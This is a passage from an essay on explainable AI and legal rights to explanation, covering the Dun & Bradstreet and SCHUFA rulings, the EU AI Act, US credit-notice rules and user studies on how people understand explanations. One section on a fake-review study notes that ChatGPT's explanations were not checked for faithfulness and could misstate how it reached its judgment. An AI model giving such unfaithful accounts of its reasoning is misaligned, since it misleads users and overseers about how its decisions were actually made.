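Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, derives the right from an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to represent her interests and values to those who make decisions about her and to adapt her behaviour to the rules they apply. On the theory of rights she uses, an interest supports a right if it is weighty and widespread, if something regularly threatens it, and if the right is necessary to protect it without too great a burden. She argues that informed self-advocacy matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't avoid, and that opacity seriously threatens it. For example, an applicant who doesn't know the rules can't follow them or show that someone misapplied them.

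Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to rule-based explanations, both causal and normative. For Ana, these would cover the rules that led to her refusal and what justifies them.

The two parts of informed self-advocacy require different information. To argue that the lender misread her income, Ana needs to know why it refused her. To decide whether to change jobs before she applies, she needs to know how the lender treats time in a job. A right to reasons for past decisions would give her that information too late, because the lender decides only after she applies.

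*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. Critics could also attack Vredenburgh's claim that explanations are necessary. If an independent reviewer corrected every wrong refusal, Ana would get a fair result without learning anything about the model. But she still couldn't advocate for herself or plan ahead, so explanations are more plausibly necessary for self-advocacy than for fair outcomes.

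Even a complete account of how a model works may not show that its rules are justified. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. A short rule can be easy to follow and still be nonintuitive. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who applies between midnight and four in the morning, because such applicants have defaulted more often. Ana could predict every decision under this rule, but she wouldn't know whether the time of an application was a good reason to refuse anyone.

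According to Selbst and Barocas, when people are given a description of a rule, they usually judge it by intuition without noticing. We accept that a lender should consider income because we already believe that income affects repayment. Machine learning is often valuable because it finds counterintuitive patterns, so intuition is a poor guide to whether those patterns are acceptable. Intuition can also lead us to accept a bad rule. A requirement of two years in a job sounds sensible, but the lender may have no evidence for choosing two years rather than one.

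Selbst and Barocas therefore want explanations of how developers built a model as well as of the model itself. The lender with the midnight rule would have to say which data it used, what alternatives it tried, and whether it checked how the rule affects people who work at night. Neither the reason for one refusal nor a full understanding of the model would provide this information.

### The dispute over European data protection law

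The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the European Union since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes, or to which the person has explicitly consented. If a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can at least express her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

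Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation. Recital 71, in the preamble, lists an explanation among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rights by themselves. The strongest basis for a right to explanation is in Articles 13, 14 and 15, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman read this phrase as a right to explanation in 2017 (Babic and Cohen 2024). *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* describes the question as a matter of some legal controversy. One argument against the right is that Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company obtains a person's data, usually before it has decided anything about her, so the company can only describe how its system works in general. If the phrase has the same meaning in Article 15, it doesn't cover the reasons for a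 particular refusal. The reply is that a person can make a request under Article 15 after a decision, and she can hardly contest a refusal without knowing the reasons for it.

The lawyers were therefore disagreeing about which explanandum the phrase referred to, the system or the single decision.

### The Court of Justice's answer

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer (CK in the judgment) a contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't be relied on to pay 10 euros a month. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that it didn't have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret.

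Dun & Bradstreet lost in 2019 but then gave CK no more information, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment. The information she already had was plainly inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information suggested that her credit standing was very good, which couldn't explain why the phone company had turned her down.

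CK asked a Vienna court to enforce the judgment, and the court appointed an expert to say what information she should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the explanation. With all this, someone good at mathematics could have worked out how the scoring system treated other people.

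The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. In principle, this includes both of XAI's aims. But the Court tied the right to the practical purpose of enabling people to express their point of view and contest the decision. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form.

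A complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The Court also held that a complicated system doesn't release a company from its duty to explain. It therefore ruled out both sending Ana a list of the network's weights and telling her that nobody could explain them.

The objection to formulas applies only to complicated ones. Ana's lender could state its whole rule in one sentence: "We approve applicants whose income exceeds their debt by at least 40, or by at least 20 if they have been in their job for two years." This is short and clear, and it would let her predict what would happen to Ben.

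The Court also suggested a simpler kind of explanation, which was to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether it would be sufficiently transparent and intelligible.

Ana's first letter, which said that an income of 60 would have been enough, shows why this suggestion needs care. The same judgment requires that a person be able to understand which of her data the company used. A letter that mentions only income fails this requirement, because the lender also used her debt and her time in her job. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), goes further than that passage and says that people must also be able to understand how the company used the data. The press release isn't binding, but it describes the understanding that Ana lacks.

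The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The Court said that if the phone company had relied on a different profile from the one CK saw, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation was true. The Court's answer lets her check her personal data, such as her date of birth, but gives her no general right to test whether the explanation correctly describes what the model did with that data.

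Trade secrets can limit what a person receives, but a company can't decide this for itself. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule. In Ana's case, a judge might read the lender's full rule but let her know only that a second year in her job would help, not by how much.

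### How other courts have applied it

Credit agencies can also argue that they only calculate scores, and that banks and phone companies make the decisions. The Court of Justice largely rejected this defence in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court interpreted Article 22 broadly, so automated scoring can itself count as an automated decision when the company that receives the score draws strongly on it.

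Austria's Federal Administrative Court took the same approach in August 2025 in a case about the credit agency KSV1870. The agency had denied making automated decisions. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the court held that the agency did make them when other companies relied substantially on its scores, and that it had to explain the procedures and principles it actually applied.

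German appeal courts have disagreed about whether a company must disclose how it weights the criteria in a score. The court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted the most important criteria. Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany* (2026) reports that the court in Stuttgart refused to order this in a similar case, citing the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment. The Stuttgart court also held that the scoring was not an automated decision, because another company made the actual decision. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment gives only limited support for withholding the weights. Under that judgment, a company need not always disclose its full algorithm, but a short list of the main criteria and their importance would reveal much less than that.

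On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the Dresden rulings in four cases because the Dresden court had not established whether SCHUFA's scores had led to a decision that seriously affected the claimants. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) explains that the Federal Court also made this easier to prove. If a claimant shows that SCHUFA sent a company her score and that the company made an unfavourable decision around the same time, courts will presume that the score was decisive. According to Presse Augsburg's *Bundesgerichtshof hebt Urteil zu Schufa-Auskunftspflichten auf* (2026), the Dresden court must now make the missing findings and decide how far the right to information extends.

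The rulings also give some idea of what is too little. In 2023, SCHUFA sent the claimants tables of their scores, rating grades and repayment probabilities, and referred them to the internet for more. Berliner Zeitung reports that these letters didn't satisfy the claimants' right to an explanation, if they have one. A repayment probability is the model's output and doesn't explain how the model produced it.

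Under these rulings, a person has a right to an explanation only after a decision has harmed her. Someone who wants to know how her score works before she looks for a flat has no right to one. This limit suits a right meant for contesting decisions, but it leaves out the part of Vredenburgh's argument about planning ahead.

Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reported that a German law due to take effect on 20 November 2026 would go further and oblige SCHUFA to explain its calculation methods transparently, whether or not a person had suffered any harm. According to t3n's *BGH-Urteil zum Schufa-Score* (2026), SCHUFA had already introduced a new score in March 2026, which rates people from 100 to 999 points on 12 defined criteria. This could help people understand the scoring system as a whole. But a bank that uses the score decides how many points are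 enough, so a person who fully understands her score of 600 may still not know whether the bank requires 550 or 650.

### Two kinds of duty in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act separates the reasons for a decision from an understanding of the system more clearly than the GDPR does. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The Act's most important duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

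| | Who must act | Who benefits | What that person should be able to do or learn | Application to credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | The deployer | Interpret the system's output and use it properly | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | Mainly the provider, through the system's design | The people who oversee the system | Know its capacities and limits, notice problems, and override or stop it | From 2 December 2027 |
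| Article 86 | Deployer | The person the decision affects | Learn what role the system played and the main elements of the decision | Formally from 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 serves the first aim. It lets the affected person ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations. Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*, points out that the provider does not have to answer the request. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require that the decision be solely automated, so it could help someone whose loan officer considered a system's recommendation before deciding for himself. It applies only where other European law doesn't already provide the same right.

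Articles 13 and 14 serve the second aim. The provider's instructions must describe, among other things, the system's accuracy, limitations and the circumstances in which it may fail. The people who oversee the system must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A general warning may not help much. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment, the note that helped people correct a faulty price estimate pointed out which apartments were unusual. A loan officer might similarly need a warning about which applicants the model tends to be wrong about.

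Ana's explanation under Article 86 will depend on what the provider told the bank under Article 13, because a bank that doesn't understand the system it bought can't tell her which elements of the decision mattered.

The dates in the table come from the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). These now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

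The amended timetable, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not postpone Article 86. But Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define these systems don't apply yet. A request for an explanation under Article 86 in 2026 would therefore probably fail, although a court could disagree.

Article 86 also applies only to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. If the hospital's pneumonia model is high-risk solely because it is a medical device, Clara's doctor will benefit from Articles 13 and 14 from August 2028, but Article 86 will not give Clara a right to an explanation.

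### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain credit refusals long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are turned down to a statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't just say that the applicant didn't reach the required score or meet its internal standards.

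This duty serves the first aim but does little for the second. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender could tell Ana that the reasons were her income and her length of employment, without saying what income it wanted or how long she should stay in her job. This explanation mentions her job, which her first letter did not, but it leaves out the target figure that the letter gave her.

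A lender also has some choice about which reasons count as the principal ones, because the commentary accepts more than one method for scoring systems. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose Ana got 20 points for income and 10 for length of employment. People who only just passed averaged 35 and 15, so income is the main reason by the first method. All applicants averaged 28 and 22, so length of employment is the main reason by the second. With two factors, the notice can mention both. But the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so with 20 factors the method may determine which ones she is told about.

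In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules against many lenders, said in guidance that a lender can't excuse vague or missing reasons by claiming that its model is too complicated to explain. The Court of Justice later said much the same about European law. The Bureau's guidance interprets a duty in the Act and Regulation B to give specific reasons, and lenders would still have that duty if the Bureau withdrew the guidance.

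### Can a lawful notice leave its reader without understanding?

Suppose a European lender sends Ana this notice: "We used your income, your debts and your time in your current job. The main reason for our decision was your income. With an income of 60, we would have approved your application." Every sentence is true. The notice is short, lists the data the lender used, and includes the kind of counterfactual the Court of Justice suggested.

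Ana could use the notice to correct a wrong figure, which is the purpose the Court emphasized. But she can't tell from it whether a second year in her job would help, or by how much, and she would probably still be wrong about Ben. The judgment leaves room for two readings of whether the notice is enough. A strict court could object that the two-year threshold is one of the "principles actually applied", which the lender has to reveal. A more lenient court could accept the notice because it shows how a change in her data would have altered the result.

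She could learn even less from an American notice. It may correctly list "income" and "length of employment" as the principal reasons, but she couldn't use them to predict any other decision.

These laws require companies to provide information, but none of them requires anyone to check what the recipient learned from it. The Court of Justice wants people to be able "fully to understand the information" they receive, but a person can understand a notice without understanding the model. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring*, ask whether the judgment improves transparency. For someone like Ana, that depends mostly on what the lender chooses to leave out.

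Article 4 of the AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their own staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Omnibus changed this to a duty to support the development of AI literacy. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the new text expressly exempts companies from guaranteeing any particular level in any individual. The change is understandable, because companies can control what training they offer more easily than what people learn from it. But a company can now comply even if its loan officers still don't understand the system they use.

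Babic and Cohen think legislators who want transparency will get very little from post hoc explanations. They recommend interpretable models where these are suitable, and accept that such models may sometimes be less accurate. But an interpretable model wouldn't guarantee a helpful notice. Ana's lender has always used a simple rule, and it still sent her a letter that left out her job.

A regulator could deal with this problem by running simulation tests on the notices. If a lender's standard letter made people worse at predicting its decisions about applicants like Ben, the lender would have to rewrite it, even if every word was true.

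## When do giving reasons and conveying understanding conflict?

Each fact a lender adds to its letter to Ana helps her predict other decisions, but makes it harder for her to find the one reason she asked for. Similar conflicts arise over how to word an explanation, how much of a model to disclose, and which model to use.

### Short reasons and full accounts

People tend to fill in what a short reason leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* measured this in 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. For each explanation, they judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open, where the right answer was that they couldn't tell. When shown a picture of how the output varied with two features, 85 per cent judged the settled statement correctly, compared with 53 per cent when shown counterfactuals. People did best on the open statements with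 counterfactuals, but only 39 per cent recognized that they couldn't tell. Those who wrongly thought they could tell were more confident than those who knew they couldn't.

A longer explanation leaves fewer gaps but takes longer to read. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 people, in which larger explanations with more ideas to keep in mind slowed people down and left them less satisfied. People may also ignore explanations altogether. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants in an online decision task often spent very little time on the explanations, which surprised the researchers who had designed them.

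Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, expected a compromise to work best. They distinguished how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system (soundness) from how much of the system the explanation describes (completeness). Ana's first letter was perfectly sound but very incomplete.

Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight songs that a prototype system had recommended. The system picked artists by finding 15 listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to pick songs by those artists. The researchers gave participants explanations on paper and asked them after each song why the system had chosen it. To vary soundness, they described the actual trees, a single tree that imitated them, or a tree with only one feature. To vary completeness, they showed 5, 10 or 15 of the similar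 listeners, and gave some groups the system's level of certainty and a diagram of the whole process. They scored understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting participants' incorrect statements about the system from their correct ones.

| Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores |
| Medium | Medium | Most scores near the bottom |
| High | Low | Scores among the worst |
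| Low | High | Second-best average score, but the three lowest ratings of trust |

The full account did not overwhelm people, though Kulesza and colleagues had expected it to. Accurate detail seems to have helped only people who also had an overview to fit it into. The two groups that saw the actual trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others, and of those two, only the group with the full account scored well.

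Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at best. A researcher also sat with every participant and kept asking questions, whereas Ana might read her letter for only a minute. The experiment shows that some people can use a full account if they study it, but not that they will. Even under these conditions, every participant at some point assumed that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although one of the sheets listed everything it used.

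### The listener's concepts and the model's

An explanation is easier to use if it relies on concepts the listener already has, but the model may not use those concepts. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using explanations of why a product review was fake or genuine.

The researchers first asked ten people how they spot fake reviews. The interviewees trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and distrusted contradictions and repeated urging to buy. The researchers then instructed ChatGPT to classify reviews and explain its answers in these terms. A second instruction turned the result into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" for shoppers. For comparison, they used a separate classifier and highlighted the words that had influenced it.

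In the main study, 166 people compared the two kinds of explanation for six reviews on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (ordinary language much better). Ratings averaged 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.04 for persuasiveness. Some people found the highlighting arbitrary because it showed which words mattered but not why.

This is good evidence about what people prefer, but it doesn't show that they understood either classifier. Naveed and colleagues did not check whether the reasons ChatGPT gave matched what had led to its answers, and their instructions weren't meant to reproduce its decision process. ChatGPT had classified all the reviews correctly, so the study couldn't show whether its explanations would have hidden a mistake. Ratings of satisfaction and understandability also correlated at about 0.99, which suggests that people were mostly reporting how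 much they liked an explanation.

An explanation can misstate how the model reached its judgment. One of the explanations was that a review contradicted itself because the writer had bought the product for a daughter's Christmas present and for a son's birthday, though a parent could easily do both. If ChatGPT had actually relied on the review's repeated praise, a shopper who believed the explanation would be wrong about the model and no better at spotting fakes.

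Naveed and colleagues accept that an explanation people understand may be untrue of the model, and that a faithful one may be useless to them. They propose judging explanations on both faithfulness and intelligibility, and suggest combining short texts with selective highlighting. A developer could also test each familiar reason before using it. In this case, she could remove the supposed contradiction from the review and run the classifier several times. If the result never changed, she would have little basis for citing the contradiction.

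### Gaming and secrecy

People who understand a model well can use that knowledge to cheat it. If an online shop announces that it flags repeated praise, writers of fake reviews can vary their wording. One of Naveed and colleagues' interviewees had noticed that fake reviewers already adapt. A reason for removing one review would help them less than a description of the whole system.

In lending, the danger depends on what the model measures. Suppose Ana has now been in her job for two years, so her income must exceed her debt by 20, but it exceeds it by only 15. If she pays off 5 of her debt from savings, she qualifies, and the lender has a safer customer. If she borrows the 5 from a friend to reduce her recorded debt, she also qualifies, although she owes as much as before. The lender could prevent this by keeping its rule secret, but better checks on debt would protect it while still letting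 honest applicants know the rule.

Individual reasons can also reveal the rule behind them, so a lender that sends out counterfactuals can't keep a simple rule secret for long. Ana's first letter gave an income of 60 when her debt was 20, so anyone who knew that only the difference between income and debt mattered could work out the threshold of 40. A similar letter to someone with two years in their job would reveal the threshold of 20. A person who saw only approvals and refusals would need seven made-up applications to find one threshold among 128 possible values.

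Even if a model is kept secret from the public, an auditor can examine all of it in confidence and check that it treats people fairly. This protects Ana from some bad decisions, though it doesn't help her plan her next application.

### Does accuracy require an opaque model?

The best-known counterexample to the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability concerns pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers compared ways to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a method that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

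In the data, pneumonia patients who also had asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that followed a rule based on this pattern and sent such patients home would have put their lives at risk. The researchers worried that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see, so they decided not to use it on patients.

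Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a model of the form

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ f<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) + Σ f<sub>ij</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>)

where p is the probability of death. Each f<sub>i</sub> is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each f<sub>ij</sub> does the same for a pair of features. A doctor can look at every curve, and a developer can remove or redraw one that is medically wrong. The model had again learned that asthma was protective, but this time people could find the error and correct it.

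The model was also at least as accurate as the opaque alternatives. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent for a random forest. Removing the asthma term might lower this score, because asthma did predict survival in the old records. A model can therefore become safer while its measured accuracy falls, so a graph of accuracy against interpretability can leave out the kind of accuracy that matters most.

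In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, who also objects to surrogates, uses such cases to argue for a policy change. She suggests that nobody should use a black-box model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version of this rule would require companies that introduce black-box models to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

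Rudin expects an accurate interpretable model to exist in many cases because a dataset often allows many different models to perform almost equally well. If L(f) is the error of model f and f* is the best model available, these form the set

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where ε is the loss of accuracy we are willing to accept. When this set is large, it is more likely to include a simple model. This is a reason to look for one, but not a proof that it exists, and finding it can take considerable work.

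The argument is most convincing for tabular data, where each column already has a meaning, such as income or age. Even there, the answer can change as methods improve. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large pretrained neural network outperformed earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 examples. The main methods it was compared with combine many decision trees and are also hard to read, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by using a simple rule. The lender has to measure this on its own data. If the rule were half a percentage point less accurate, the lender would make about 50 more mistakes in 10,000 applications, which it could weigh against the errors that people would catch by reading the rule.

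Large language models have no interpretable substitute. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and the model must be able to produce an enormous number of different texts, so a short list of rules or a set of curves can't replace it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which most of the weights were zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks were much easier to trace, but the models were far less capable than leading ones and took a lot of compute to train for their size.

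A lender can still use a language model only to read Ana's payslips and fill in her income, and then use a simple rule to decide on the loan. A loan officer couldn't follow how the model read the payslips, but could check the income figure against them and apply the rule by hand.

People can misread short explanations even when the model is interpretable. The misreadings in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* all concerned logistic regressions and decision trees, which are standard examples of interpretable models. Each explanation was true of its model but showed only one aspect of it.

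### Explanations in stages

Developers can partly avoid choosing between a short account and a full one by giving people the details in stages. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed explanations of the data used to train a model. People who received the details step by step took in significantly more content than those with summaries, but reported about the same mental effort. People who received all the details at once didn't produce consistently better critiques than those who had only summaries. Still, people preferred the summaries because they felt comfortable with them.

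Letting people ask questions should help too. Afroogh and colleagues report that, in Hoffman's review of 34 systems, interactive adaptation contributed most to people's understanding but was the kind of explanation developers used least.

However, answering someone's next question may not correct a mistake she has already made. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change as each feature varied. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important. Ana made the same assumption, which led her to think that her time in her job didn't count.

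The researchers then showed all three explanations together, so that the right information was available for every question. Many participants kept relying on the explanation they liked best. They treated the other explanations as confirmation when these seemed to agree with it, and sometimes ignored them when they didn't. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably correct these mistakes. One participant read the feature attribution and still thought the counterfactual showed which features were important.

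This is a problem for the earlier proposal in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) to pair explanations so that each compensates for what the other lacks. The interviews suggest that people also need to learn why the first explanation can't answer their question. The 2026 paper's improved chatbot therefore points out when a question goes beyond the explanation, says why, and only then offers a different one. If Ana asked whether her time in her job mattered, the chatbot would tell her that a counterfactual can't rule this out, and then show her what effect a second year in the job would have.

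In an online experiment with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognize what they could not learn from each of the two explanations tested, the feature attribution and the curves. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can start with a short reason and still prevent the wrong conclusions people tend to draw from it. But recognizing the limits of an explanation is only part of understanding a model. Someone who knows that she can't yet predict Ben's result still has to learn how.

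### Learning about errors and weighing evidence

Another way to combine the two aims is to tell people like Clara's doctor where a model tends to go wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short descriptions of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. Their 225 participants judged reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them notice the AI's failures and rely on it more where it did well, but they can't help with failures the developer hasn't found.

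Miller, whose earlier survey of everyday explanation shaped much of the field, argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that a system should let people choose which possibilities to consider and give them the evidence for and against each, rather than simply recommend an answer and then defend it. Miller's approach makes it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking, and it gives people reasons they can combine with what they already know.

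Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, implemented this idea with a measure called the weight of evidence:

w(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

The weight of evidence is positive if the evidence e is more likely when hypothesis h is true than when it is false, and negative if e is less likely. Suppose that, given everything else the hospital knows about Clara, a normal temperature is half as likely if she has pneumonia as if she doesn't. The likelihood ratio is ½, so the temperature counts against pneumonia. When Clara mentions the paracetamol, her doctor can discard the temperature as evidence. This doubles the odds of pneumonia from 1:24 to 1:12, raising the probability from 4 per cent to nearly 8. The doctor can make this correction because she knows what evidence the system considered and how much weight it gave each piece.

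In their experiments, people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI with this approach than when they were given a recommendation, or an explanation without a recommendation. People using this approach were also slightly more likely to reject good advice than those given a recommendation. The results support Miller's proposal as a way to help people decide, but they don't show how well people could predict what the system would do afterwards.

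### Proposals that remain untested

Some recent designs make understanding a goal in its own right. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) argues that understanding can be valuable even when people no longer need to check an AI's work. It refers to the mathematical manuscripts and proofs that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. If a computer has verified a proof, a mathematician has an excellent reason to accept the theorem but may not understand why it is true.

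Zhu and colleagues propose five design patterns. One is to build a separate model for explanation, so that the system producing the results doesn't have to be simple. Another is to give different audiences different views of the same evidence. The researchers applied the patterns only to two hypothetical cases, one on an energy technology and one on public investment, and acknowledge that these do not establish whether the designs work.

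The studies they cite suggest that success will depend on how the help is designed. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that people who had received unrestricted help from AI did worse when they later had to work without it. Kestin and colleagues found the same year that a structured AI tutor improved learning. Buçinca and colleagues designed decision support to improve both people's accuracy and their learning, but the gains in learning were less consistent. The help that produces the best immediate decision may therefore teach people less than help that requires them to work out the answer themselves.

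Naveed and colleagues suggest combining text with highlighting, and Afroogh and colleagues argue for a new direction that includes systems adapted to particular groups of users. Both proposals also need testing. A useful experiment would compare one of these designs with a simpler explanation that takes the same amount of time. After a few weeks, researchers could remove the AI's help and ask people to predict its answers to new cases and find its mistakes.
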